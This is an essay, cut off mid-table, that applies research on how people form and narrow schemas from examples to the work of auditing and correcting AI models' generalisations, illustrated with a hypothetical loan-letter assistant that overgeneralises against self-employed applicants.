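# Schema Induction as a Model for Auditing and Correcting What AI Systems Have Generalised

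## What an audit of a model's generalising has to find out

A schema is an abstract structure that several examples share. In an example from Bein (2025), anyone who has eaten in a few restaurants knows that in a new one the menu will come before the food and the bill after it. Schema induction means forming a schema from concrete examples. Psychologists have studied how people do this, and how they narrow a schema that turns out to be too broad. Their findings may help people audit AI systems, because an AI model also learns from examples and applies what it has learned to new cases. Its developers often do not know in advance how broadly it will apply a pattern.

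Models learn these patterns in training, and developers do not write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a modern model is a network of simple connected units, and that a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. A language model is first pretrained to predict a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical reports for one customer and business letters for another. The result is an enormous collection of connection strengths that contains no written rules.

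A learner generalises when it applies what it learned from particular examples to new cases. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) use "generalisation" for a process (building a rule or category from data), a product (the rule or category itself) and an operation (applying it to new data). Someone examining a finished model from outside usually sees only the operation, through the model's outputs, but wants to know the rule or category the model has learned. The process is mostly hidden too, since the public and policymakers know little about how companies build their most advanced models.

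An overgeneralised pattern is one that a learner applies to more cases than it should. Ilievski and colleagues say that overgeneralisation in a model shows up as confident false predictions that ignore a critical difference. One of their examples is a model that predicts something about a person from the statistics of that person's demographic group. An audit here is an attempt to find out what pattern a model follows, and the auditor is either a person or an AI system working for one.

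### Four discouraging letters

Suppose a lender uses an AI assistant to draft letters to loan applicants. The lender fine-tuned the assistant on letters by its own staff, who discouraged self-employed people on low incomes and encouraged everyone else. An auditor reads four of the assistant's letters, all of them discouraging and all addressed to self-employed people on low incomes.

At least three patterns would produce those letters. The assistant may be discouraging (a) self-employed people on low incomes, (b) all self-employed people, or (c) anyone who mentions a business. Self-employed applicants have to describe their business on the form, so each group contains the one before it. The lender intended only (a). Whether (a) is fair or even lawful is an important but separate question, about the lender's policy rather than what the model generalised from it.

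More letters of the same kind cannot rule out any of the three patterns, because everyone in group (a) also belongs to groups (b) and (c). A long run of them might make the wider patterns look less likely, but only if the auditor has reason to think that the letters are a fair sample of all the discouraging ones. Other applicants would separate the patterns much faster:

| Applicant | If the pattern is (a), self-employed on a low income | If it is (b), all self-employed people | If it is (c), anyone who mentions a business |
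|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, low income | Discouraging | Discouraging | Discouraging |
| Self-employed, high income | Encouraging | Discouraging | Discouraging |
| Salaried, mentions a sister's bakery | Encouraging | Encouraging | Discouraging |
| Salaried, mentions no business | Encouraging | Encouraging | Encouraging |

The self-employed applicant on a high income is a contrasting case, which is an example much like another but different in the feature that matters. If the letter to this applicant is encouraging, only (a) fits. If it is discouraging, (a) is ruled out, and the auditor still has to use the salaried applicant with the sister's bakery to decide between (b) and (c). Machine-learning papers often call a contrasting case a counterfactual when somebody makes it by editing an existing example.

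The three patterns are a simplification. The four letters also fit an assistant that discourages everyone on a low income, and from what the auditor has seen so far, it may discourage everyone. Real patterns also don't have to be nested. Ilievski and colleagues mention an image classifier that could tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. It would be right about nearly every orange and avocado in its test set, even though colour has little to do with what makes something an orange.

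### Where the word "schema" comes from

Accounts differ on who brought the word "schema" into psychology. Samiei, Precup and Richards, in *The Schema Spectrum*, credit Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, start from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who credited the neurologist Henry Head. Head had used the idea before the First World War to explain how people keep track of their posture and movements.

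Piaget described schemas as frameworks that let a child organise and interpret experience. Samiei and colleagues give the example of a child who has a schema for dogs and calls every furry four-legged creature a dog. The child is fitting new experience into an existing schema, which Piaget called assimilation. The child then learns that the ones that meow are cats and changes the schema, which Piaget called accommodation. The child's original "dog" schema is an overgeneralised pattern, and the cat is the contrasting case that leads the child to correct it.

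Bartlett brought the word "schema" into the study of memory. In *Remembering* (1932) he defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences", and he thought it worked without the person's awareness. His participants, who had European backgrounds, read an indigenous North American story about seal hunting, and when they retold it they remembered the characters as fishing or sailing. An auditor could presumably make the same error, and after reading thirty similar letters may remember the thirty-first as more typical than it was.

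American psychologists largely neglected this idea. One reviewer placed Bartlett's experiments outside the mainstream of American memory research, and Brewer and Nakamura attributed the neglect to a clash with the stimulus-response psychology of the time. The idea came back in 1975, when Marvin Minsky in artificial intelligence, David Rumelhart in cognitive psychology and several others published schema theories. Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony soon described schemas as "data structures for representing the generic concepts stored in memory". In this account, a schema has variables, constraints on what can fill each variable, and default values for when nothing else is known. This version suits the loan letters well. A schema for the assistant's discouraging letters would have variables for the applicant's work and income, and patterns (a), (b) and (c) differ in how loosely they constrain those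 variables.

From the 1980s on, Dedre Gentner studied how schemas form. On her account, people match the parts of two examples by the role each part plays, a process called structural alignment. They can then use the structure common to both as a schema, separate from either example. The matching also highlights alignable differences, which are differences between matched parts, such as a low income in one application and a high income in another.

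Researchers still have no agreed definition of a schema. Bein calls schemas "notoriously elusive and ill-defined", and Samiei and colleagues doubt that any sharp line divides them from other kinds of memory. An auditor can probably work without an agreed definition, because auditing the assistant only requires asking what structure a set of letters has in common and how far that structure extends.

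### Two learners

The loan example has two learners. The assistant learned its pattern from whatever the pretraining text contained about money, work and refusals, and then from the staff letters. The auditor is trying to learn the assistant's pattern from its outputs. Their evidence is very different, and either can overgeneralise without the other doing so. If the assistant discourages only self-employed people on low incomes and the auditor concludes that it discourages all self-employed people, the auditor has overgeneralised and the assistant is doing what the lender wanted. If the assistant discourages anyone who mentions a business and the auditor reports no problem, the assistant has overgeneralised and the auditor has missed this by drawing the pattern's boundary too narrowly.

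Seeing another output can correct an auditor's wrong idea of what a model has learned, but correcting a wrong pattern in the model requires further training. The application from the self-employed person on a high income can help with both. The auditor can submit it to the assistant and learn from whatever letter comes back, even if nobody knows what the right letter would be. To correct the assistant, the lender does need to know the right letter, because it trains the assistant on the application paired with that letter.

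*Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, makes nearly the same distinction for robots. A person first learns what the robot can and cannot do, then teaches it by giving feedback, and then has to learn how the changed robot behaves and compare it with the old one. The lender has to do the same after the assistant goes through another round of training, because the auditor's earlier conclusions describe a system that is no longer in use.

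### The argument in four premises

The case for bringing the psychology of schemas to bear on AI models runs as follows:

1. People abstract a schema by comparing examples.
2. Contrasting cases narrow a schema that is too broad.
3. An auditor who reads a model's outputs is a learner of this kind.
4. The model, which drew its pattern from training data, is a learner of this kind too.

If all of this holds, auditors should build their audits from comparisons between outputs, and developers should build their corrections from contrasting cases.

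The argument in this form combines work from separate fields. The claims about people come from cognitive and educational psychology, including well-known experiments with stories that share a hidden solution. The claim about models comes from machine learning and, more recently, neuroscience. Researchers in human-computer interaction come closest to stating the whole argument.

Booth and colleagues give the clearest account of auditors, although they write about robots. They hold that people form a conceptual model of a robot by watching it, and that theories of human concept learning therefore apply. They reviewed 35 papers on human-robot teaching and learning and found that the researchers in every one had used some principle from these theories without knowing it. One of the theories, the variation theory of learning, recommends an order in which to show examples. The learner first sees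 the same thing repeated, then one aspect varying while the rest stays fixed, then that aspect fixed while the rest varies, and finally everything varying together. By that standard, the loan auditor, with four letters to four similar applicants, has barely got past repetition. But a review of other people's designs can show only that the theories fit those designs, not whether people understand a robot's behaviour better when they see it in this order.

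Other studies have worked with text instead of robots. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) drew on related theories to help people, including auditors, compare many outputs at once. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) used a tool called Mocha to connect both learners, the person and the model, in one loop. *Schemex* (2025) describes software that groups examples, proposes a schema for each group and refines it by contrast with examples it has held back. This software comes very close to implementing the first two premises, but its users wanted to understand the structure of things like creative writing and memes, not the behaviour of a model.

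The premise about the model is the weakest of the four. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) asks, "Will educational theories that work for human learners also work for AI?" Samiei and colleagues tend to think so, at least for schemas. They argue that language models, much like people, take in new information quickly when it fits what they have already learned, distort it when it partly fits, and need retraining when it conflicts. But they also say that any memory spread across this type of network would behave the same way. So a model could show all of these effects without comparing two examples as a person does.

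There is also evidence that people and models generalise differently. Ilievski and colleagues hold that people tend towards sparse abstractions and statistical models towards probability distributions, and that the two carry over to new cases differently. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares people and models directly using an invented verb. People readily generalised from the verb's form, even when they attached no meaning to it, and the paper calls the generalisations natural to people and to models "quantitatively and qualitatively quite different". An invented verb is very different from a loan letter, but one would hope to see people and models agree in such a small, clean case.

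The advice on correction could hold even without this premise. Ilievski and colleagues note that one can expect a statistical learner to generalise only within the range of its observations, and a contrasting case adds an observation where the assistant's pattern differs from the lender's intention. But it would no longer follow that a few such cases are enough, as they may be for a child who hears that the one that meows is a cat.

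The advice on audits seems safer, though not entirely safe, because it rests on how people learn. An auditor can test only the patterns they think of, and (a), (b) and (c) are easy to think of. If models generalise along lines that people do not, the assistant may be reacting to the length of the application, or to a word like "invoice" that happened to be common in the applications staff turned away. An auditor who compared letters by work and income might never think to check their length.

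## How people abstract a schema from examples

The first premise is that people abstract a schema by comparing examples. Much of the evidence comes from one puzzle, the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker used to study problem solving. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour and will die unless a doctor destroys it. A strong enough ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue it passes through. A weak ray would harm neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

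One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray does no harm to the tissue it passes through, but their combined strength destroys the tumour where they meet. Psychologists call this the convergence solution, and only about one person in ten thinks of it unaided.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether a story about something quite different would help. In their story, a general wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator has mined them all so that a small group can pass safely and a large force would set off the mines. The general needs the whole army to take the fortress. He divides it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together. The story and the problem have hardly an object in common, but their parts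 play the same roles:

| Role | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the middle | Fortress | Tumour |
| Force that could overcome it | Whole army | Strong ray |
| Obstacle to using that force directly | It would set off the mines | It would destroy healthy tissue |
| Force that can pass safely | Small group of soldiers | Weak ray |
| Solution | Groups arrive together by different roads | Weak rays meet at the tumour from different directions |

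The match isn't perfect, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the strong ray would be unharmed but would destroy the tissue. Gick and Holyoak point out that this mismatch disappears in a slightly more abstract description, in which a direct attack at full strength is impossible. The story's usefulness therefore depends partly on how much detail the reader leaves out.

When Gick and Holyoak told students to use the fortress story and let them reread it, 76% found the convergence solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 students who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who had no such hint, only 3 did, and their questionnaire answers suggest that perhaps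 only one of them had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference. Students did somewhat better when the fortress story was the only one they had to memorise, with 43% finding the solution without a hint and 76% finding it by the end.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, report that typically about 30% of people who have read the story find the solution before a hint, and about 75% do after it. Since about 10% find the solution without reading the story, they estimate that only about 20% used the story without prompting. So most people can apply a structure they have read about, but far fewer notice without a hint that it applies.

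People also carry over structures that do not fit the new problem. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 other students to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road, and ten of these later suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment would not work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The instructions asked for every idea, even ones the students might later reject, so it's not clear how many believed this one would work.

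### One story and two

If people remember the fortress story as being about a general, it may help to have them store something more abstract. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried three ways of doing this with a single story. They had students summarise it, stated the principle behind it, and showed a diagram of the principle. None of these helped much. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people rarely applied the principle to the new problem unprompted, even when the experimenter had spelled it out.

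Students did much better with two stories than with one. In the second story, a shed is on fire and a single bucket of water has no effect. The fire chief has the neighbours fill their buckets, stand around the shed and throw the water all at once. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to describe how the two stories were alike, the students often wrote down a schema without being asked for one. The better the schema, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem. The statement and the diagram helped a great deal when students had two stories, though they had done little with one.

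A likely reason is that a reader with only one story cannot tell which details are essential. A good summary of the fortress story will include the dictator and the mines, because the story is about them. A reader who compares the fortress story with the fire story finds no counterpart for the dictator and can drop him, while the many small forces from all sides appear in both. The stated principle presumably also makes more sense with two stories, because the reader can see that "force" has to cover both soldiers and water.

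*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested whether comparing two stories helps or whether reading a second story is enough. All the students read and summarised two stories, and some also described how the stories were alike. Among students who read both the fortress and the fire story, 47% of those who compared them solved the radiation problem without a hint, against 16% of those who did not. Those who did not compare them did no better than students who read one of the two stories along with an unrelated one (16% with comparison and 25% without). After a hint the difference disappeared, and 68% of those who had compared the stories and 74% of those who had not had solved the problem. Comparing the stories seems to have made the solution easier to notice but no easier to use.

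The groups were small, so the 47% is nine students out of 19 and the 16% is three out of 19. The students who compared the stories also did more work on them, and Catrambone and Holyoak accept that the extra effort alone might explain the advantage.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) also tested comparison on more practical material, teaching novices negotiation strategies from written cases. They called learning by comparing examples "analogical encoding". Novices who learned this way did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately. The more help people had with the comparison, the more they transferred what they had learned. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later described comparison during learning as the best-established way to get people to apply a structure to new cases, but noted that people often study cases one at a time.

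### How the matching works

Gentner's structure-mapping theory breaks structural alignment, and what follows from it, into steps precise enough to run as a computer program. *The Structure-mapping Engine* describes a program by Brian Falkenhainer and Ken Forbus that takes formal descriptions of two situations and matches them by structure alone.

Two of the loan assistant's discouraging letters can illustrate the steps. Suppose one is to a florist with a market stall. The assistant writes that her takings are low and vary with the season, that she might therefore miss repayments, and that she should wait before applying. It adds that she could apply sooner if she found a guarantor. The other is to a freelance translator whose main client is a chain of flower shops. The assistant writes that his fees are low and arrive irregularly, that he might therefore miss repayments, and that he should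 wait. Both letters begin by thanking the applicant for their patience.

1. The reader matches relations. In both letters low earnings lead to a risk of missed repayments, and that risk leads to the advice to wait. It doesn't matter that a market stall is nothing like a translation.
2. The reader keeps the correspondences one-to-one and consistent. The florist can correspond to only one thing in the other letter. The flowers might tempt a reader to pair her with the flower shops, but she earns the money in her letter and the shops pay it in the other. She therefore corresponds to the translator, and the flower shops correspond to the customers at her stall.
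3. The reader prefers connected systems of relations to isolated ones, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. The chain from earnings to repayments to advice counts for more than the thanks at the top of each letter, which connect to nothing else.
4. The reader abstracts what the matched parts have in common. The stall and the translations drop out. What remains is a self-employed person with low and uneven earnings, a doubt about repayment, and advice to wait.
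5. The reader projects inferences from one letter to the other. The florist's letter connects the advice to wait with the offer about a guarantor, and the translator's letter has nothing in that place. The reader may now expect the assistant to accept a guarantor for the translator too. This is only a guess, but the auditor can test it by asking the assistant.

These two letters, like the auditor's first four, are too alike to show how far the pattern extends. Step 3 may cause a different problem. If auditors prefer connected systems, they will tend to build their schema around the reasons the assistant gives in its letters, which may not be what made it write a discouraging letter. A stray trigger such as the word "invoice" would probably have no connection to those reasons, so an auditor matching the letters could easily miss it.

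### Why a good schema may not come to mind

In most of the experiments so far, the radiation problem came soon after the stories and in the same session. Catrambone and Holyoak describe an earlier study by Spencer and Weisberg (1986) in which some students read the stories with an experimenter and then got the problem from their instructor as a class demonstration. Hardly any of these students solved it without a hint, and those who had written good schemas did no better than the rest. Needham and Begg add that the problem was in a different ink and typeface from the stories. However, most of the students had written poor schemas, so the study was a weak test of what a good schema can do.

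Catrambone and Holyoak had students compare two stories and then spend half an hour on a questionnaire that seemed to belong to a different experiment. Only 11% then solved the radiation problem without a hint, about what one would expect from people who had read no stories. After a week the figure was 7%. With a hint, 78% of the students who had written reasonable schemas reached the solution, against 48% of those who had written poor ones, so the schemas were still of some use. Since students did not do much worse after a week than after half an hour, Catrambone and Holyoak think the change of setting was the main reason so few solved the problem unaided, though they grant that time can hardly pass without some change of setting.

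They then tried to restore unprompted solutions. Rewording the problem slightly, to describe the rays as reaching the tumour "all at once", helped some students. Of those who had compared the stories and written reasonable schemas, 40% now solved the problem without a hint, compared with 6% of those with poor schemas.

More detailed questions also seemed to help. When Catrambone and Holyoak simply asked how the stories were alike, students often wrote about things like a hero who saves the day. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help solve the radiation problem. In a later experiment, some students answered detailed questions, including why it mattered that the soldiers and the water arrived at the same time, and also worked on a third problem with the same solution. Of these students, 86% wrote reasonable schemas and 36% solved the radiation problem without a hint. Among students who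 answered more general questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the two stories, and had no third problem, the figures were 26% and 10%.

In the last experiment, 23 students had the detailed questions, three examples and the reworded problem. A week later, after an unrelated task, 74% of them found the convergence solution without a hint. This is by far the best result after a long delay, but the experiment cannot show whether the questions, the third example or both produced it.

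People can sometimes solve a new problem without a hint several days later with less preparation than this. Holyoak and Koh tested psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would shatter the surrounding glass, and a weak laser would do nothing. Without a hint, 81% suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks left out the radiation problem. Holyoak and Koh attribute this mostly to the similarity of the two problems. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and the glass encloses the filament much as healthy tissue encloses the tumour.

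To find out which kind of similarity matters, they turned the light bulb problem into a story with a solution and wrote four versions of it. Some versions had ultrasound instead of a laser. This is a surface difference, because it has no bearing on why the solution works. In some versions the glass was in no danger, and the obstacle was that no single machine was strong enough. This is a structural difference, because several machines are still necessary but there is no longer any glass to protect by aiming them from different directions. Students read one version, did some unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the radiation problem:

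| Version of the story | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Without a hint, surface and structural similarity mattered about equally. After a hint, surface similarity made almost no difference (68% for the laser versions and 64% for the ultrasound ones), but structural similarity still mattered (78% for fragile glass and 54% for weak machines). *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* reports a similar split between the kind of similarity that reminds people of an earlier case and the kind that lets them draw sound conclusions from it.

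This makes it hard to find a structure shared across different subjects. Two cases from different subjects are, almost by definition, unlike each other on the surface, so one will seldom bring the other to mind, even if the person would understand the connection once somebody pointed it out. Holyoak and Koh expect experts to be better at finding distant analogies, citing research on physics which shows that novices see the surface of a problem where experts see its structure.

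### What an auditor is likely to notice and to miss

People abstract schemas by comparing examples, but mostly when someone asks them to compare. An auditor who reads the assistant's letters one at a time and writes a note on each is working much like the students who summarised a single story, and will probably form a weak schema. Putting two letters side by side is probably not enough either, so the auditor should have to write down what they have in common. A supervisor can also check this description, since someone who writes that both letters are "polite but negative" will probably not recognise the pattern when it turns up again.

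The results with one story also cast doubt on a common way of briefing people. Suppose the lender warns its auditors that the assistant may treat irregular income as a sign of unreliability, and shows them one example letter. This combines a stated principle with a single example, which did little for the students. Two examples that look quite different should work better, especially if the auditors have to explain what the two have in common.

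Patterns that spread over several topics are harder to spot. Suppose the lender also uses the assistant to answer complaints and arrange appointments. The assistant asks self-employed customers for more proof than others when they dispute a payment, and it offers them later appointments. In all of its work, it treats self-employed people as less deserving of the lender's time and trust. An auditor reading a reply to a complaint will tend to think of other replies to complaints, not the loan letters, because the replies look alike. The connection is even less likely to come to mind if the auditor reads the complaints on a different day and in a different program. Each oddity may then seem too small to report, or the auditor may find the pattern in the loan letters, where it is easiest to see, and report it as a problem with loans.

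Auditors have one advantage over the students, who had no reason to connect a story about a general with a tumour. An auditor knows that one model wrote all the outputs and is looking for patterns in them. This works like a permanent hint, so auditors should notice more than the lowest figures suggest. But the hint is much vaguer than the one some students got. Gick and Holyoak suspected that students who had memorised three stories tried each one in turn, which they noted would be impractical in most everyday situations. An auditor with 10,000 outputs has about 50 million pairs to choose from, and knowing that some of them belong together does not help much in finding them.

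The questions that helped students most would also be hard for an auditor to ask, because they depend on already knowing the pattern, as asking why the soldiers and the water had to arrive at the same time depends on knowing the convergence solution. An auditor who does not yet know the assistant's pattern can ask only general questions, such as what the customer wanted, what stood in the way and what the assistant did about it. When students were asked similar questions about goals, obstacles and methods, only 10% then solved the problem unprompted.

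Comparing the puzzling cases themselves may be a partial remedy. In later work, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson gave management consultants two negotiation cases. Consultants who compared the cases were better at recalling a similar one from their own past than consultants who analysed them separately, even though they had experienced it long before the experiment. An auditor who compares an odd loan letter with an odd reply to a complaint might similarly remember an appointment that seemed unremarkable at the time. But the auditor would first have to think of comparing the letter with the reply.

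## How contrasting cases narrow a schema that is too broad

The argument's second premise is that contrasting cases, such as the loan assistant's letter to a self-employed person on a high income, narrow a schema that is too broad. An early and very precise account of how this could work comes from a computer program.

### The arch and the near miss

Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, which became a book chapter in 1975, describes programs that learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. The best-known of these concepts is the arch, which is two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program describes a scene by listing the blocks and the relations between them, such as which block rests on which. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* summarises the procedure in three steps:

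1. The program takes one arch as its first definition of the concept. It has no way yet to tell which details of this arch are essential.
2. It compares the definition with other arches and generalises it to include them. If the second arch has a wedge on top instead of a brick, the definition now allows either.
3. It compares the definition with near misses, which are almost arches but not quite, and restricts the definition to exclude them. Suppose the teacher pushes the two uprights together until they touch, and tells the program that this is not an arch. The program adds to its definition that the uprights must not touch.

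The third step works because only one thing changed. If the teacher had also taken off the top block, the program could not have determined which change meant the structure was no longer an arch.

A teaching version of the program from the University of Edinburgh keeps two descriptions of an arch. The lower one starts as a single arch in full detail, and the upper one starts empty, so it fits anything. The user supplies arches and near misses until the two descriptions match. An auditor could track the loan assistant in the same way. The lower description would be "self-employed people on low incomes", the upper would be "everyone", and patterns (b) and (c) would lie in between.

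However, the program has a teacher who already knows what an arch is. In a summary of *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, Murdock (1997) notes that the program learns from a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples. An auditor has no such teacher and cannot tell in advance whether a changed application will produce a near miss. An encouraging letter to the self-employed person on a high income would be a near miss, but a discouraging one would be another example.

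### Why similar things are easier to tell apart

Structural alignment may explain why near misses should help people as well as programs. Low takings in one letter and high takings in another are an alignable difference because they lie in matched parts, while an offer about a guarantor that has no counterpart in the other letter is a non-alignable difference.

People have to match two things before they can see an alignable difference between them. Similar things are easier to match, so differences are easier to notice between things that are very alike. Eyal Sagi, Gentner and Andrew Lovett found that adults could name a difference between two pictures faster when the pictures were similar. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, cite another experiment, in which people found an error in a skeleton faster when they compared it with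 a correct skeleton than when they compared it with a mirror image of the same correct skeleton.

Smith and Gentner give two reasons why near misses work well. Even a novice can match them easily, and there are then few other differences to distract from the important one.

### The wobbly skyscrapers

The best-known test with children took place at a Chicago exhibit where families build model skyscrapers. The towers often collapsed because young children tend to use only horizontal and vertical pieces. A diagonal brace would steady the frame by dividing a rectangle of beams into triangles, which can't lean over. In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested whether two or three minutes of comparison could teach children to use a diagonal brace.

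Researchers divided 110 children aged six to eight into three groups. The first group saw two model buildings that were identical except that one had diagonal braces where the other had horizontal pieces. The second group also saw a braced and an unbraced building, but these differed in width and one had beams sticking out, so they were harder to align. The third group had no training. Children in the first two groups guessed which building was stronger, then wiggled both to find out. The experimenter confirmed which one was stronger but did not point out the braces.

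All the children then spent about a quarter of an hour building a skyscraper with their families. Afterwards each child, alone with the experimenter, got one beam with which to fix a wobbly frame. The paper does not give percentages for the repair task by age in its text, but Northwestern University's *Wobbly No More*, a press release about the study, has them for the eight-year-olds:

| Group | Added a brace while building with family (all ages) | Placed the beam diagonally in the repair task (eight-year-olds) |
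|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-align pair | 8 of 30 | Over 80% |
| Hard-to-align pair | 12 of 31 | About 60% |
| No training | 2 of 30 | About chance (50%) |

While building with their families, children who had seen either pair used braces more often than untrained children, with no reliable difference between the two pairs. Ease of alignment mattered only in the repair task, where children who had seen the easy pair did better than both other groups. The press release says the hard pair also helped, but across all ages the paper found no reliable difference between that group and the untrained one. Older children did slightly better, but this trend was weak. There were only 33 eight-year-olds across the three groups, so the gap between 60% and 80% could be a difference of two or three children.

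Parents' words may have made up for a poor comparison. Of the 12 children with the hard pair who added a brace, ten did so after a parent used a word such as "diagonal" or "brace". Only two of the eight with the easy pair had heard such a word first. Gentner and colleagues treat this as only a hint, but it suggests that people can find a difference in a poorly matched pair if someone gives them a word for it.

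Zheng and Gentner (2026) describe a follow-up in which six-year-olds had to explain why the braced building was stronger. Nine of the 18 children who saw the easy pair mentioned the brace, compared with three of the 18 who saw the hard pair and none of the 18 who saw only one braced building. The children who saw the hard pair mostly talked about the buildings' shape and other surface differences.

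When these children had to repair another model building, though, those who had seen the single building did at least as well as the others. They placed the beam diagonally 78% of the time, compared with 61% for those who had seen the easy pair. They may have copied the building they remembered. The last task was to steady a toy motorcycle, and it was harder to copy the solution from a building. 67% of the children who had seen the easy pair succeeded, compared with 39% in each of the other two trained groups and 11% of those with no training.

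These studies are good evidence that a close contrast can draw attention to a feature people would otherwise miss, but weaker evidence that it narrows a schema they already hold. The children had guessed at random which building was stronger, so they had little to unlearn.

### Comparisons that widen a schema

Comparison can also make a schema broader. Zheng and Gentner showed children four gardens. Two had brown soil and healthy carrots, and two had red soil and sick carrots. One of the red-soil gardens also had a broken sprinkler, and the other had a tree that blocked the sun. A child could blame the red soil for both, or find a separate cause for each. The children then predicted what would grow in four new gardens in which the sprinkler and the tree stood on brown soil.

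Five- and six-year-olds who had to explain the sick carrots while the first four gardens were still in view made an average of 3.4 out of 4 predictions that fitted the soil explanation. The average was 1.2 when the experimenter had put those gardens away. It was 2.2, about what guessing would give, when the gardens stayed in view but nobody asked for an explanation at the start. Four-year-olds needed more help, averaging 3.0 when the experimenter asked them what was alike about the gardens and 1.3 when nobody did.

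Comparing and explaining work well together, but here they led children to one broad cause instead of two narrow ones. An auditor who compares only discouraging letters and asks why the assistant wrote them may similarly settle on "self-employed" because it covers them all. Comparing a discouraging letter with an encouraging one should narrow the schema.

There is also evidence against choosing the most similar pair available. In *The Effects of Similarity and Individual Differences on Comparison and Transfer*, Day, Goldstone and Hills (2010) taught 90 middle-school students about feedback. In positive feedback, a change leads to more of the same, as when people buy a stock because others are buying it. In negative feedback, a change works against itself, as when lynxes multiply and eat so many hares that the lynxes begin to starve. Each student used two computer simulations, then wrote about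 how they were alike and different. Each simulation showed either positive or negative feedback, in either a stock market or slime mould.

The students who improved most at classifying new examples had compared simulations that differed in both respects, although Day and colleagues had expected the best results from simulations that were alike in one respect and different in the other. Students who compared similar simulations got slightly worse, and on average the students did not improve. One possible reason for this difference is that people who compare two very similar cases keep irrelevant details in the schema because both cases share them. A student who has seen two stock markets may think that feedback has something to do with buying and selling.

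This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the museum study. The children had to discover a feature that nobody had mentioned, whereas the students were given definitions of both kinds of feedback and had to recognise each kind in new subjects. A close pair may be better for finding a feature, and a more varied set for learning how widely it applies. Many distinctions have no near miss to illustrate them. For these, Smith and Gentner recommend encouraging people to align the cases before listing the differences. In their experiment, this changed which differences people noticed, and the kinds they noticed predicted how well they classified new cases.

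### Two other accounts of contrast

Educational researchers arrived at similar advice in other ways. Ference Marton, from Sweden, developed variation theory, the source of the teaching order that Booth and colleagues recommended for robots. Marton held that people notice a feature only when it varies while the rest stays the same. Someone who has only seen red things cannot learn what "red" means by looking at more of them, but a green ball beside a red one makes the colour stand out.

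Marton and Gentner would both approve of a near miss, because keeping everything else the same makes the one difference easy to see and the two cases easy to match. But Gentner thinks people first find what two cases have in common, which then makes the differences visible, whereas Marton thinks they must see a feature differ between cases before they can learn that it stays the same across varied ones. Marton would therefore be wary of starting with two stories that share a solution, like the fortress and the fire. Marton's variation theory is also mainly advice for a teacher who knows which feature is critical, while Gentner's structural alignment describes what happens in the learner's mind.

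In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford studied how contrasting cases prepare people to learn. Some of their college students looked for patterns in simplified results from memory experiments and then heard a lecture on the theory. They predicted the results of a new experiment better than students who had summarised a text before the same lecture, and better than students who had studied the simplified results twice without a lecture. On this view, contrasts help people notice distinctions, but people may still need an explanation of why the distinctions matter. Comparison has a larger role in structural alignment, where the schema is what remains after the cases are matched.

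This suggests that a good pair of letters may not be enough for an auditor. It may also help to have a colleague who can propose a pattern once the auditor has seen the difference. The parents in the museum may have done something like this when they talked about diagonals.

### Why a contradicting case may change nothing

An auditor who has read thirty discouraging letters to self-employed people has formed a belief and may defend it against contrary evidence. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes how scientists and students respond to data that contradict their theories. In one classroom, a teacher dropped a heavy block and a light block together to show that they fall equally fast. Some students decided that the heavy block had landed first by a margin too small to see, and others decided that the blocks must weigh the same. In another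 classroom, a teacher used two meters to show that a light bulb does not use up current, and students said the equipment was broken.

Chinn and Brewer first listed seven kinds of response. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, added professing uncertainty after testing the list. All eight are easy to imagine in an auditor who believes that the assistant discourages every self-employed person, and who then sees an encouraging letter to one with a high income:

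| Response | What the auditor might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Read on without making a note |
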